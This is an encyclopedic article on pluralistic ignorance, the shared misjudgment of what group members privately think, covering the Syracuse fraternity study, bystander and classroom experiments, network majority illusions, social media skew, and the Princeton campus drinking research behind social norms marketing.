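# Pluralistic ignorance: how misjudging what others think keeps unwanted norms in place

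## What pluralistic ignorance is

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when members of a group share a mistaken belief about what most of them privately think. People often follow what they believe others want, so the mistake can keep a practice going after many or most members have stopped wanting it. The American social psychologist Floyd Allport and his student Daniel Katz introduced the term in 1931. Researchers in psychology, sociology, political science and economics have since applied it to racial segregation, campus drinking, women's employment and public inaction on climate change.

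### The Syracuse fraternities

The usual example comes from Syracuse University in New York State. On May 10, 1926, the university dismissed all classes for two hours, and 4,248 students filled out an unsigned questionnaire about college life. Katz and Allport explain in *Students' Attitudes* (1931) that they asked only for check marks so that no one could be identified by their handwriting. The psychologist Dale Miller describes the best-known result in *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023). Most white fraternity members reported no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, but they consistently voted to exclude them, believing they were in the minority.

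Four terms help explain the case. A private attitude is what a person thinks is right or desirable, whatever he says or does in public, such as a member's own view on admitting minority students. A second-order belief is a belief about what other people think, such as his guess about his fraternity brothers' views. The other two terms concern norms, and the World Bank's *What's up with gender norms?* credits them mainly to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri and the psychologist Robert Cialdini. A descriptive norm is what people believe others do. The Syracuse members correctly believed that their brothers voted to exclude minority students. An injunctive norm is what people believe others approve or disapprove of. The members believed that most of their brothers disapproved of admitting minorities, but on Miller's account they were wrong.

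Katz and Allport's own summary is more complicated than the retellings. They asked students whom they would keep out of their fraternities and rooming houses, and found that no more than 5% would admit Black students to close social relations. Students often attributed such exclusions to public opinion and their house's reputation, and denied that personal feeling played a part. Katz and Allport suspected that this was partly an excuse. In a passage that Murphy quotes in *Pluralistic Ignorance*, they blamed a wrong estimate of group opinion, but added that loyalty to the fraternity let students "rationalize their own personal prejudices under the cloak of a more liberal motive". They also found that members who thought of the fraternity as a real entity, beyond its individual members, were the most likely to explain exclusion by its traditions and good name.

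Later writers mostly dropped the suspicion. The psychologist Charles Korte wrote in 1972 that a majority of members favored inclusion. In 2014 the philosophers Bjerring, Hansen and Pedersen wrote that no individual student had any objection. *pluralistic ignorance* (2019), a blog post of collected quotations, quotes both versions. Isenberg and Brauer (2024) still cite the study as a case of people conforming to an opinion they wrongly take to be the norm. The fraternities illustrate the idea well but are weaker evidence for it, because nobody can now tell how many of the students who blamed their brothers were honest about their own views.

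That doubt also applies to the idea of a private attitude. Katz and Allport argued that what a student tells his roommate and what he tells a professor both belong in an account of how he behaves. They did not treat the first as his real opinion and the second as a fiction. In this literature, "private" means what people report when they have little reason to fear an audience. Such reports are usually the best available evidence of what people want, though they are sometimes flattering to the people who give them.

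### Two definitions

Researchers use the term in a strict sense and a looser one. In the strict sense, most members of a group hold one view and believe that most of the others hold the opposite. Richman (1973), in *A Study of Pluralistic Ignorance*, describes this as a conflict between the actual majority and the presumed majority. The fraternity study, as it is usually told, fits this definition. An old slogan, which Miller traces to Katz and Richard Schanck in 1938, extends the definition from most members to all of them: "no one believes, but everyone believes that everyone else believes". Some writers also require every member to act against his own belief and to treat the others' actions as strong evidence of what they think. Few real groups could meet these requirements, since almost any group has some members who like the norm.

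The looser definition needs only a systematic difference between what the group thinks and what its members estimate that it thinks. Reed College's *What is Pluralistic Ignorance?* describes the measurement. Researchers average the members' own attitudes, average the members' estimates of the group's attitude, and compare the two. The perception gap is the second number minus the first:

perception gap = average estimate of support − actual support

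A case can meet the gap definition of pluralistic ignorance without meeting the strict one. In a study of young married men in Saudi Arabia, 87% privately approved of women working outside the home, but the average respondent guessed that 63% of his peers did. That underestimate of 24 percentage points is large enough to meet the gap definition. The case does not meet the strict definition, because a man who guesses 63% correctly believes that most of his peers approve and only underestimates how many.

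Even specialists slide from one sense to the other. The economist S Anukriti, who wrote the World Bank post that reports these figures, opens it by saying that a Saudi man will probably guess that most of his neighbors disapprove. An average guess of 63% does not support that. (Strictly, it does not rule it out either. If 51 men in 100 guessed 45% and the other 49 guessed 82%, the average would still be about 63%, and most of the men would believe themselves outnumbered. Settling the matter takes the whole spread of guesses.)

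Which definition is more useful depends on what people are trying to judge. The strict one matters where they ask themselves which side is winning, as in a vote. But a group with 52% support in which everybody guesses 48% also meets it, and a survey of ordinary size could hardly tell that four-point gap from noise. The size of the gap matters where people ask how much disapproval to expect. The average Saudi respondent thought that 37 of every 100 peers did not support women working, when the true number was 13. That difference may decide what a man who fears gossip does, even though he knows he is in the majority. The gap definition also works for attitudes measured on a scale, such as how comfortable a student feels with heavy drinking, where there is no clear "opposite" view.

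A gap can run in either direction. Korte's own study, at Vassar College, found students who overestimated how liberal their peers were.

### Related ideas

Pluralistic ignorance is a group's misjudgment of what its own members think. It differs from what the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, which is publicly expressing, under social pressure, a view one does not hold. A fraternity member who votes against a Black applicant may sincerely want an all-white house, or he may want to admit the applicant but vote no to avoid trouble with his brothers. His ballot looks the same either way, but only in the second case does he falsify his preference. A lone dissenter in a house that really is hostile to the applicant can do this while judging his brothers correctly. A group can also misjudge itself when no one falsifies a preference, for instance when news coverage gives a small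 faction most of the airtime.

In the spiral of silence, an idea of the German opinion researcher Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, a vocal minority comes to look like the majority. Members of the real majority think they are outnumbered, so they fall silent and conform. Meeting more of them then doesn't correct the mistake, because they now behave like the minority. Pluralistic ignorance is the mistaken belief about the majority that this process produces and depends on. Miller points out that people who comply with a norm they dislike sometimes come to support it sincerely, and their belief about the majority then becomes true.

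Readers most often confuse pluralistic ignorance with false consensus, the tendency to assume that other people are more like oneself than they are, partly because the two sound like opposites. Statistically, false consensus is a correlation in which people who hold a view give higher estimates of its popularity than people who reject it. Pluralistic ignorance is a difference between the group's average view and its members' average estimate of that view. A group can show both at once, as in this invented house of five members.

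| Member | Would he admit minority students? | How many of the five does he think would? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 2 |
| B | Yes | 2 |
| C | Yes | 1 |
| D | No | 1 |
| E | No | 0 |
| **Whole house** | **3 of 5 (60%)** | **1.2 on average (24%)** |

On average, the three supporters guess that the house has 1.67 supporters, and the two opponents guess 0.5. Each side sees the house as somewhat closer to its own view than the other side does, which is false consensus. The correlation between a man's view and his guess is about 0.76. But the house as a whole underestimates support by 36 percentage points. All five men believe that supporters are in the minority, and Member C thinks he is the only supporter, so the house shows pluralistic ignorance on either definition.

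The two measures can also vary separately. If every man's guess were 1.8 higher, the average guess would be exactly right, but the correlation would still be 0.76. If all five had guessed 1 instead, they would still be badly wrong about the house, but their guesses would be unrelated to their own views.

False consensus alone does not produce a collective error, and a little algebra shows why. Let T be the true average view in the group, and suppose each member starts from T and shifts his estimate some fraction k of the way toward his own view x:

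estimate = T + k(x − T)

Members whose own view (x) is above the average of all members' views (T) guess too high, and members whose view is below it guess too low. These errors add up to zero, so the average estimate is correct even though nearly everyone is wrong. A perception gap arises only if something pushes many members' estimates in the same direction.

False uniqueness is closer to pluralistic ignorance because it also involves a difference between averages. The term usually refers to people rating themselves above the average person on some good quality, such as honesty or driving skill. Miller separates it from pluralistic ignorance because the comparison is normally with people in general, and because researchers seldom trace its causes or effects to life in a group. The two can be hard to tell apart. Richman's thesis lists a classroom exercise by the psychologist Roger Brown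 as an example of pluralistic ignorance. Brown asked students to make risky choices, and they consistently guessed that they were at least as daring as their classmates. He explained that they admired daring and credited themselves with more of it. That sounds like false uniqueness, except that the students were comparing themselves with their own class rather than with people in general. The fraternity case can be read similarly, since a student who thinks he is more tolerant than his fraternity brothers may partly be flattering himself.

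### Why only a group can have it

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many members of a group make the same mistake about what the group thinks, so that their average belief about the group's attitudes differs from the average of their actual attitudes. Because the term describes a group, one student who misreads his fraternity is not an example of it, and a student who judges his fraternity correctly may still belong to one that is. The sociologist Hubert O'Gorman stressed that the members are confident in their mistaken belief, so "ignorance" here does not mean uncertainty.

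Some authors treat pluralistic ignorance as an individual's error. *Pluralistic ignorance*, a paper on the concept's use in management research, defines it as a mistake of social comparison in which someone holds an opinion and wrongly believes that others hold the opposite. That describes well what happens to each member, but it would also cover one badly informed newcomer to a group whose other members all judge it accurately. The group-level reading excludes the newcomer, and it does not require a group to have thoughts of its own. In *The Group Fallacy in Relation to Social Science*, Allport called the idea of a group mind misleading and harmful. On his view there are only individuals, whose beliefs about one another can all be wrong in the same direction.

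### From Allport to the 1980s

In *Social Psychology* (1924), Allport asked why a man in a crowd of five thousand gets more excited than a man in a crowd of five hundred, when both can see only the people near them. He answered that the man in the larger crowd imagines the unseen thousands reacting as he does, and their supposed agreement strengthens his own reaction. Allport called this an "impression of universality", or an illusion of universality when the agreement did not exist. He thought newspapers exploited this illusion. One of his examples was a petition for lower streetcar fares, which supporters wound on a giant reel and hauled to the State House by truck, although one man could have carried it in a wheelbarrow.

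Miller treats this illusion as the idea that Allport later renamed pluralistic ignorance. The two are related, but the 1924 version is mostly the reverse of the modern one. Allport's crowd member projects his own feeling onto everyone else, which is closer to false consensus, while the Syracuse student, as later writers describe him, thinks everyone else differs from him. The 1931 book contains both ideas. In it, a student's belief that an opinion is universal can strengthen a prejudice he already has, but he can also cite that belief in place of his own feelings. The modern meaning is narrower and covers only people who misjudge a group whose majority quietly agrees with them.

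The term drew little attention at first. Stuart Rice's *Review of Students' Attitudes by Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport* praised the book as a model of questionnaire research but did not mention pluralistic ignorance. Miller counts 13 entries for the term in psychology's main database in the five decades after it was coined, fewer than in 2022 alone. Sociologists and opinion pollsters kept using it, mainly in work on white Americans' views of segregation. Social psychologists had turned to laboratory experiments, which are poorly suited to studying a mismatch between a community's attitudes and its customs.

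The idea returned to social psychology through work on small groups. Bibb Latané and John Darley argued in 1970 that witnesses to an emergency each hide their alarm and take the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Irving Janis's 1972 account of groupthink described committees whose members keep their doubts to themselves because each supposes that the rest agree. In 1987 Miller and Cathy McFarland described confused students who ask no questions in a lecture and assume from the silence that everyone else has understood. These cases widened the concept. The Syracuse students had misjudged one another's attitudes toward a rule, but bystanders and confused students misjudge how others see the situation in front of them, and no unpopular norm need be involved. The cases also raised a difficulty for sociologists' earlier explanation that groups misjudge themselves when members seldom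 see one another, because here the members were in the same room.

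## How people come to misjudge what others think

In *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, Miller separates two ways people come to misjudge what others in their group think, because the sociologist Robert Merton's explanation, that members seldom observe one another, does not fit a silent lecture hall, where students can see one another. In a face-to-face group, people see everyone but misread them, because members hide their own doubt or alarm and take the same composure in others as real. In a large group, people see only some of the members, and the ones they notice are often unusual. Meeting more people can correct the unrepresentative sample in a large group, but it does not correct the misreading in a face-to-face one.

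### Students who do not ask questions

Fear of embarrassment is enough to explain why confused students keep quiet in a lecture. *Towards a Live Anonymous Question Queue To Address Student Apprehension* (2019) reports a survey in which 41% of students were uncomfortable asking questions in class, and the reason they chose most often was fear of asking a dumb one. In *When Social Comparison Goes Awry* (2024), a chapter first published in 1991, Miller and McFarland find it more surprising that each student takes the others' silence as a sign that they understand, despite knowing that his own silence is not.

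In a 1987 experiment, Miller and McFarland gave students a deliberately confusing text and told them to come to the experimenter if they had serious trouble with it. Nobody came. Confused students admitted that fear of embarrassment had held them back, but Miller reports that they thought the other participants hadn't come because they weren't confused.

Miller and McFarland's explanation starts from their finding that participants thought they were generally more socially inhibited than other people. In a passage that *The Irrationality of Pluralistic Ignorance* quotes, they write that people consider themselves "more bashful, hesitant, self-conscious, and so on than the average other". A person feels his own embarrassment directly, but he knows other people's only from outward signs, which they try to suppress. He therefore has much more evidence of his own timidity than of anyone else's.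 If he concludes that the others are bolder than he is, their silence seems to him a sign that they understand.

Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning (2005), in *The illusion of courage in social predictions*, measured how much people overestimate one another's boldness. Half the students in a lecture class of 174 received a real offer of $5 to perform a mime in front of the class, knowing that the instructor would call on some of those who agreed. 15% agreed, but the same students guessed that 39% of the others with the offer would. On average, they wanted about $20 to perform and thought the others would do it for about $11.

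The remaining students answered the same questions about a hypothetical performance. Of these, 31% thought they would mime for $5 themselves, twice the share who agreed when the offer was real, and they guessed that 43% of the students with the real offer would accept. People who only imagine an embarrassing situation underestimate how bad it will feel, and that probably added to their error. But it cannot explain the mistake of the students who had the real offer, because they felt the fear themselves and still expected others to feel less of it.

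These students misjudged each other's courage, which is not yet a mistake about each other's opinions or understanding. Some arithmetic shows how the one can lead to the other. Suppose a student has 20 classmates and thinks it equally likely that all of them are lost or that none of them are. Suppose also that each lost classmate would ask a question with probability a, independently of the rest. If nobody asks, the probability that they are lost is

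P(lost | silence) = (1 − a)²⁰ / [(1 − a)²⁰ + 1]

If a is 1%, the answer is 45%, so the silence has told him almost nothing. If he believes that a is 10%, the answer is 11%. A small overestimate of each classmate's courage, repeated over 20 classmates, is enough to persuade him that he is alone. (The example leaves out his own confusion, which ought to make him suspect from the start that the lecture was hard.)

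Philosophers disagree about whether it is reasonable for a confused student to conclude from his classmates' silence that they understand. Bjerring, Hansen and Pedersen argue that in most cases it is, because what he observes of the whole group outweighs what he knows about himself. *The Irrationality of Pluralistic Ignorance* argues against weighing the two and compares the student to a shopper who sees a red table, then reads a notice that the store sometimes uses colored lights. The notice is no evidence that the table is another color, but the shopper can no longer trust how it looks. Similarly, the student knows from his own case that silence can hide confusion, so he should suspend judgment about the others. Miller and McFarland's participants could reply that they are unusually timid, but a person's own fear shows him only that it is strong, not whether other people's is weaker.

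That argument seems right about the ordinary classroom, though it allows exceptions. If the professor had begun by saying that no previous student ever had trouble with the material, a confused student would have good reason to think he was alone in his confusion. The dispute is about which values of *a* in the formula he is entitled to assume. He has only his own case to go on, and in it the confused student did not ask.

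A student can also misjudge what others think without believing that he is timid. The experiments in *The illusion of transparency* (1998) showed that people overestimate how easily others can read their feelings. Liars thought their lies were easier to detect than they were, and people who felt disgust thought it showed more than it did. A student who thinks his confusion shows, and sees only calm faces around him, will conclude that the others aren't confused. He doesn't realize that he looks as calm as they do. In Miller and McFarland's account, he may realize this but think that his calm look has a different cause from theirs.

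Outside the classroom, too, people attribute the same behavior to one cause in themselves and another in others. Miller describes research by Nicole Shelton and Jennifer Richeson in which Black and white college students said they would like more contact with the other group. Each group attributed its own reserve to fear of rejection and the other group's to a lack of interest. Strictly, these students misjudged another group rather than their own, but they made the same inference as the students in the lecture.

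People sometimes recognize that public behavior does not reflect private opinion. *Agenda Setting and The Emperor's New Clothes* describes an experiment in which participants predicted what members of a group would say and think about a blue design and a yellow one. When a popular speaker was involved, participants expected the others to vote for yellow in public but still prefer blue in private. They did not expect this difference when the speakers were anonymous. However, these participants were outside the group and had been told about the pressure on its members. Someone in a silent classroom has to infer that the others are under pressure while hiding his own confusion.

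The error can also arise without a long-standing norm. *The evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (2024) presents a computer model in which each individual has a concealed opinion and an outward behavior, and may imitate the others. When individuals had no memory of earlier rounds and influenced one another strongly, the error appeared over a wide range of imitation rates. With memory, it reached high levels only when the tendency to imitate was moderate. The model is too simple to show how often real groups make this error, but it suggests that a group of strangers can.

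### Bystanders in a smoke-filled room

Latané and Darley's best-known experiment, published in 1968, applied the same idea to emergencies. Male students filled out a questionnaire in a waiting room while smoke came in through a vent in the wall. Of the students who sat alone, 75% left the room to report it. When three students sat together, somebody reported the smoke in only 38% of the groups. In another version, two of the three people were the experimenters' assistants, who noticed the smoke, shrugged and kept writing. Only 10% of the students who sat with them reported it.

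Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report it, the chance that at least one would do so would have been 1 − 0.25³, or 98%. Groups reported it less often than that. Latané and Darley suggested that people don't want to overreact in public, so each bystander keeps up "an unruffled front" that misleads the others. The students who did not report the smoke generally told the experimenters afterwards that they had decided it was not from a fire and thought it might be steam, or vapor from the air conditioning.

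The version with the assistants produced the most dramatic figure, but it is weaker evidence for pluralistic ignorance. The assistants knew the smoke was harmless, so a student who thought they were unworried was right. Only the groups of three real participants could have shared a false belief that the others were unworried.

Even those groups' behavior could have other explanations, and *Counteracting deliberate ignorance of academic bullying and harassment* describes two. When more people are present, each feels less responsible and can leave the reporting to somebody else. People may also avoid finding out what is wrong because knowing would distress them or oblige them to act. A third possibility is inhibition. A student could suspect a fire, guess correctly that his neighbors suspect one too, and still not want to be the first to make a fuss. *Booze, Bars, and Bystander Behavior* found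 that people who had drunk alcohol helped faster when others were present. This fits inhibition better than misreading, since there is little reason to think that alcohol makes people better at reading faces.

The students' explanations count somewhat against these alternatives, because a man who is merely leaving the job to others has no need to believe that the smoke is steam. But he may have come up with that explanation afterward to excuse himself. To distinguish misreading from the other causes, researchers need to know how alarmed each person was and how alarmed he thought the others were, which a count of who left the room doesn't show. The experiment clearly shows that people are less likely to act when others are present, but it only indirectly supports pluralistic ignorance as the reason. Miller and McFarland's study gives better evidence on that point because they asked their participants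 to explain the others' behavior.

### Loud members and public roles

In a village, a prison or a college, nobody can watch everyone, so people judge the group by the members they notice. Schanck's 1932 study of a small American community with a large Methodist presence is an early and detailed example. Residents tended to think the others held more conservative views than they did on a number of religious and moral questions. Schanck lived among them, and some who condemned card games in public played cards with him in private. Miller notes that Schanck blamed much of the misjudgment on one particularly vocal and devout resident. But because some residents behaved differently in private, even a villager who ignored her and kept careful track of everyone else's public conduct would have misjudged the group's views.

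Researchers found a similar pattern among prison guards and inmates from the 1960s to the 1990s. Members of each group assumed that their peers were more hostile to the other group than they themselves were. In 1982 John Klofas and Hans Toch reported that the guards and prisoners with the most hostile views were the most likely to see themselves as spokesmen for their group. Stanton Wheeler had suggested in 1961 that inmates hostile to the staff tended to reach positions of influence. In a 1988 study cited in *The Irrationality of Pluralistic Ignorance*, Kelsey Kauffman found that many officers sometimes sympathized with inmates but acted cold and indifferent on the job, partly because they feared rejection by other officers. A new officer would therefore hear hostile views from the most vocal guards, and the quieter ones would appear to share them.

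At Vassar, where students overestimated their peers' liberalism, Korte attributed the error to a conspicuous minority of the most liberal students and faculty. He proposed as a general rule that the side of an issue that represents the group's own values is "more frequently and loudly advocated by its adherents". The rule is useful because it predicts which way a group will err. People should overestimate piety in a Methodist village, toughness in a prison and liberalism at a liberal college. But Korte offered this explanation after he had found the gap, and moderate students who kept their views to themselves would have produced the same gap with or without a loud minority.

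Ordinary members of a group can mislead one another even without extremists. Donald Willower and John Packard found in 1972 that few schoolteachers favored strict, distrustful control of pupils, but that most believed most of their colleagues did. They suggested that teachers feel they must present a united front to students, so each sees the others mainly in their stricter public role. Miller adds that this need not involve deception, because people who represent a group in public often act as they think a good member should, and may do so sincerely. Their colleagues go wrong only if they assume that these people talk the same way in private.

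James Kitts tested this kind of explanation against a psychological one. Kitts (2003), in *Egocentric Bias or Information Management?*, studied five vegetarian housing cooperatives, where members who broke the rules hid the fact and told only people they trusted. Members generally overestimated how much support the rules had, and their estimates depended on whom they knew. The rival explanation was that people project their own preferences onto the house, and the results did not support it. That finding bears on false consensus as well. A member who eats meat may think meat-eating is common because other meat-eaters confide in him, and no projection is needed. (Miller also mentions one very visible resident whose nickname was the "vegan fascist", but even without such a person the selective confiding would have hidden much of the dissent.)

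### The majority illusion

People can misjudge what their group thinks even if nobody hides their views and nobody is louder than anyone else. This can happen simply because the people with the most friends hold an unusual view. Lerman, Yan and Wu (2015) named this effect in *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks*. A person is under a majority illusion when most of their contacts hold a view that most people in the whole network do not.

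Imagine a cooperative of ten people with a ban on meat in the kitchen. Two of them, A and B, want to keep the ban, and the other eight would drop it. A and B are friends with everyone. The other eight form four pairs of friends, so each of them is friends with A, B and one other person who would drop the ban.

| Members | View of the ban | Friends | Friends who favor the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Keep it | 9 each | 1 of 9 (11%) |
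| C to J | Drop it | 3 each | 2 of 3 (67%) |

Everyone in this house tells the truth to friends. Each of the eight opponents still finds that two of his three friends favor the ban. If he judges the house by his friends, he concludes that he is in the minority. The average estimate of support for the ban is 56%, and actual support is 20%, so the perception gap is 36 percentage points. (An opponent who counted himself as well would see two against two, which is less misleading but still far from the truth.)

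The illusion arises because popular people appear in more friend lists. If all ten members wrote down their friends, the lists would contain 42 names, and 18 of those would be A or B. Lerman and colleagues give the general formula:

q(k) = k × p(k) / ⟨k⟩

Here p(k) is the share of people who have k friends, ⟨k⟩ is the average number of friends, and q(k) is the share of all friend-list entries that people with k friends take up. A and B take up 9 × 0.2 / 4.2, or 43%, of the entries, about twice their share of the house. They make up an even larger share of the eight opponents' entries, because those lists are short and A and B fill most of them. The illusion is strongest in networks like this one, where people with many friends are linked mainly to people with few.

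The error in people's estimates also depends on who holds the minority view. Suppose that C and D, who are friends, wanted to keep the ban, and that A and B now wanted to drop it. A and B would each see two supporters among their nine friends, C and D would each see one among three, and the other six would see none. Nobody would see a majority for the ban, and the average estimate would fall to 11%. The friendships and the level of support would be the same as before, but the average estimate would now be too low instead of too high.

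Simulations show how large the effect could be. Lerman and colleagues built networks of 10,000 members, gave 5% of them a trait and varied how strongly the trait was correlated with popularity. In the networks with the most extreme hubs, most of the contacts of 60% to 80% of members could have the trait. In a real network of links between political blogs, a trait that 20% of the blogs had could be present in most of the contacts of 60% or 70% of them. *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (2024) gives a smaller example from the friendships in a karate club of 34 people. If a particular eight members held an unpopular belief, 24 of the other 26 would see it in at least half of their friends. The researchers chose who had the trait in all of these cases, so their results describe what members of such a network would see but do not establish that real members hold false beliefs.

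Later work has narrowed down when to expect the illusion. *On the Graph Theory of Majority Illusions* (2023) shows that in some networks the illusion can never affect most members, while *What Makes Majority Illusion Easy to Detect?* (2026) includes a network in which it affects every member. *Majority Illusions in Large Random Networks* (Venema-Los, Christoff and colleagues, 2026) proves that if opinions are scattered at random, the probability that most members see the wrong majority goes to zero as the network grows. If opinions depend on how many connections a person has, the probability still goes to zero when every pair of people is equally likely to be linked, but it can go to one in networks with a few very well-connected hubs.

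An uneven network can mislead most of a large group only if its popular members differ from everyone else on the question at hand. That is plausible for some behavior. Lerman and colleagues suggest that if heavy drinkers are more popular, this may help explain why adolescents overestimate their friends' drinking. But people tend to make friends with those who share their views. If the eight opponents in the invented house had spent more time with one another, they would have discovered that they were the majority.

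### Social media

Social media also distorts people's impressions of what others think, because some users post far more than others. Suppose that 10 members of an online group of 100 hold an extreme view and post 20 times a week, while the other 90 post once a week. The extreme members then write 200 of the 290 posts, or 69%. If the platform's ranking algorithm shows each of their posts to twice as many readers as other posts, they account for 82% of what people see, even though nobody has lied. A newcomer, or an AI system that learned the group's norms from its posts, would have to know who wrote each post to discover that only one member in ten holds the extreme view.

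*A century of pluralistic ignorance* cites 2023 research on real platforms by William Brady and colleagues, who concluded that a minority of politically extreme users create most of the political content that people see. Ranking algorithms that favor engagement show provocative posts to more people, and the attention gives users a reason to take more extreme positions. In 2019, Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues found that a "loud fringe" writes a disproportionate share of comments about climate change. News coverage has also given people who deny climate change more attention than their numbers warrant. Miller considers this visibility one important reason why people in many countries underestimate how much others worry about the climate.

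Miller points out that an unrepresentative sample misleads people only if they fail to notice that it is unrepresentative or do not adjust enough. So a skewed feed does not produce a perception gap if readers know that a few users write most of the posts and adequately allow for it. Counting posts does not reveal how well readers adjust. Researchers have to change what some users see, leave other users' feeds alone, and ask both groups what they think most people believe.

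## Campus drinking: the gap, its effects and the campaigns against it

Student drinking at American colleges is probably the most closely studied case of pluralistic ignorance. Researchers measured how far students misjudged one another's views, and colleges then spent years trying to correct the mistake. The colleges had practical reasons to try. DeJong and Langford cite estimates that 50% to 80% of campus violence is related to alcohol, and note that heavy drinkers get poorer grades.

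### The Princeton studies

In 1993 the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus*, which reported four studies of Princeton undergraduates. Alcohol was central to Princeton's social life. Most older students belonged to eating clubs that served free alcohol from Thursday to Saturday night, as Wardwell (1999) explains in *The Effects of the Outdoor Action Frosh Trip on Freshmen's Adaptation*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis. A student who had spent a night looking after a drunk roommate might dislike the drinking, but at the next party he would see classmates who looked happy with it.

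Prentice and Miller began by asking 132 Princeton students how comfortable they felt with drinking habits at the university, and how comfortable they thought the average undergraduate felt. On an 11-point scale, students rated their own comfort at 5.33 on average and the average student's at 7.04, a gap of 1.71 points. Women and men rated the average student's comfort almost the same (7.07 and 7.00), but women rated their own at only 4.68 and men at 6.03, so the gap was more than twice as large among women.

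The students also marked the range in which they thought the middle half of their classmates would fall. They expected their classmates to be more alike than they were. Prentice and Miller linked this to Allport's illusion of universality, because students overestimated both how much support heavy drinking had and how uniform that support was.

Everyone in this survey answered the question about themselves first, so the order might have produced the difference. People may also have pictured a stereotype, because "the average student" is vague. Prentice and Miller therefore surveyed another 242 students, had half of them rate other people first, and asked about friends as well. According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a project that reconstructs classic experiments to test whether AI models answer as people did, students again thought they were less comfortable with drinking than others were,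 including their friends.

Students can misjudge whether a friend enjoys drinking and still know how much he drinks, because only the drinking is visible. A study of 108 students in a residence hall, summarized in *Using social network analysis to examine alcohol use among adults*, found that they accurately judged how much the friends they named drank and overestimated only the drinking of other residents.

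For the next study, Prentice and Miller telephoned 25 female and 25 male second-year students in September and again in December. They chose second-year students because they had already seen how people drank at Princeton but had not yet settled into habits of their own. The interviewers asked how comfortable the students were with campus drinking, how comfortable they thought the average student was, and how much they drank. Over the semester, the men's attitudes moved toward the position they had wrongly attributed to the average student, but the women's did not.

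The last study concerned the university's recent ban on beer kegs on campus. Prentice and Miller asked 94 students to rate their own view of the ban and the average student's on a scale from 0 to 10. Students believed that the average student disliked the ban more than they themselves did. Those who felt out of step offered to collect fewer signatures against the ban and spend fewer hours planning protests. They also expected to attend fewer reunions and thought they were less likely to donate to Princeton later, which Prentice and Miller took as signs of alienation.

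The evidence on alienation comes from the keg ban study, and Schroeder and Prentice (1998) report in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* that it appeared among both men and women. Some retellings combine this study with the semester study. Wardwell writes that women in the semester study became more alienated, and Aghbolagh, Ye and colleagues (2022) describe the women's reaction in similar terms in *Coevolutionary Dynamics of Actions and Opinions in Social Networks*. But the questions Wardwell lists for the telephone interviews cover only comfort and drinking.

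### Does the error make students drink?

The two comfort surveys found that students misjudged one another. They can't show that the misjudgment made anyone drink, because Prentice and Miller did not change what anyone believed.

The semester study is better evidence because the men misjudged their classmates before their own attitudes changed. But they might have become more comfortable with drinking just because they went to more parties in the fall and got used to them, whatever they thought their classmates felt. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare men who overestimated their classmates' comfort with men who judged it correctly, and 25 men are too few for that.

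The shift in men's attitudes also failed to reappear a few years later. Schroeder and Prentice followed 79 first-year men at Princeton for four to six months. On a scale from 1 to 11, the men's own comfort with drinking hardly changed, from 7.15 to 7.05, while their estimate of the average student's fell from 7.87 to 7.12. These men closed the gap too, but by lowering their estimate of their classmates' comfort. Schroeder and Prentice suggest that new students were less sure of their estimates and so gave them up more easily, or that the university's campaigns against heavy drinking had begun to change campus opinion. The later result makes it harder to treat the 1993 one as a general fact about how men respond to norms.

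Aghbolagh and colleagues reproduced the 1993 pattern in a computer simulation, which may look like independent support. In their model each person has an opinion and an action, here to embrace or reject heavy drinking, and updates the opinion by this rule:

new opinion = (1 − λ)[(1 − γ) × friends' average opinion + γ × own starting opinion] + λ × own action

The number λ (lambda) measures how strongly a person's behavior shapes their opinion, and γ (gamma) measures how firmly they hold on to their starting opinion. For women, the researchers set λ to 0.2 and γ to 0.8, which gave the starting opinion a weight of (1 − 0.2) × 0.8, or 64%, and behavior a weight of 20%. For men, they set λ to 0.6 and γ to 0.3, which gave the starting opinion a weight of 12% and behavior 60%. They based these choices on Prentice and Miller's remarks about men and conformity. With these values, simulated men whose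 actions follow the crowd will almost inevitably come to approve of what they do. The simulation shows that the explanation is consistent but does not test whether it is true.

The keg study has a different difficulty, because its measure of how far a student feels from the average depends partly on his own opinion. A student who doesn't mind the ban will seem out of step, and he also has little reason to collect signatures against it. The important test is whether the reluctance appears whatever a student's own view is, as Prentice and Miller expected. Reunions and donations are harder to explain in this way, but there the cause could run in the other direction. Someone already unhappy at Princeton may assume he disagrees with everybody about kegs as well.

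### How a survey became a marketing method

H. Wesley Perkins, a sociologist at Hobart and William Smith Colleges in New York State, and the psychologist Alan Berkowitz had found a similar gap in 1986. They gave students five statements about drinking and asked them to choose the one closest to their own feelings and the one closest to the general campus attitude. According to Schroeder and Prentice, almost two thirds of the students chose for themselves the moderate view that it was acceptable to get drunk occasionally if it did not interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20% chose either of the two more permissive statements, but more than 60% thought one of those two represented the campus.

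Colleges had mostly tried to frighten students about alcohol or teach them to make responsible decisions. Perkins and Berkowitz suggested telling students how much their peers actually drank. If students drank partly to keep up with classmates whose drinking they overestimated, accurate figures would reduce the pressure to drink. The Dartmouth's *An accidental creation* (2002) describes how this idea grew into social norms marketing, in which a college surveys its students and publicizes the results. A typical poster says that most students on campus have four or fewer drinks when they go out.

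One of the earliest campaigns, which Michael Haines ran at Northern Illinois University from about 1990, seemed to work very well. Over several years, the share of students who thought binge drinking was the norm there fell from about 70% to 51%, and the share who reported doing it fell from 43% to 34%. But this was a single university with no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much drinking would have fallen anyway.

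According to The Dartmouth, the 1986 study compared how much students drank with how much they thought their peers drank, but the result Schroeder and Prentice report from it is about attitudes. The difference matters because most campaigns that followed publicized what students do (a descriptive norm), whereas the Princeton studies were about what students approve of (an injunctive norm).

Which message a college needs may depend on what its students misjudge. Suppose that 60 of every 100 students stop at four drinks, but most people guess that only 40 do. A poster about drinking would correct that error. Now suppose that 60 of every 100 students often get drunk, that everyone knows it, and that 70 wish there were less of it. A truthful poster about behavior would then only advertise heavy drinking, but students could learn something new from a poster about what they want.

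Messages about behavior can also lead some students to drink more. A student who usually has one drink may increase his drinking after learning from the poster that four is normal. A message about approval gives him no number to aim for, but it is harder to prove, because he can doubt that his classmates were honest about their feelings in a survey, particularly after watching them at a party.

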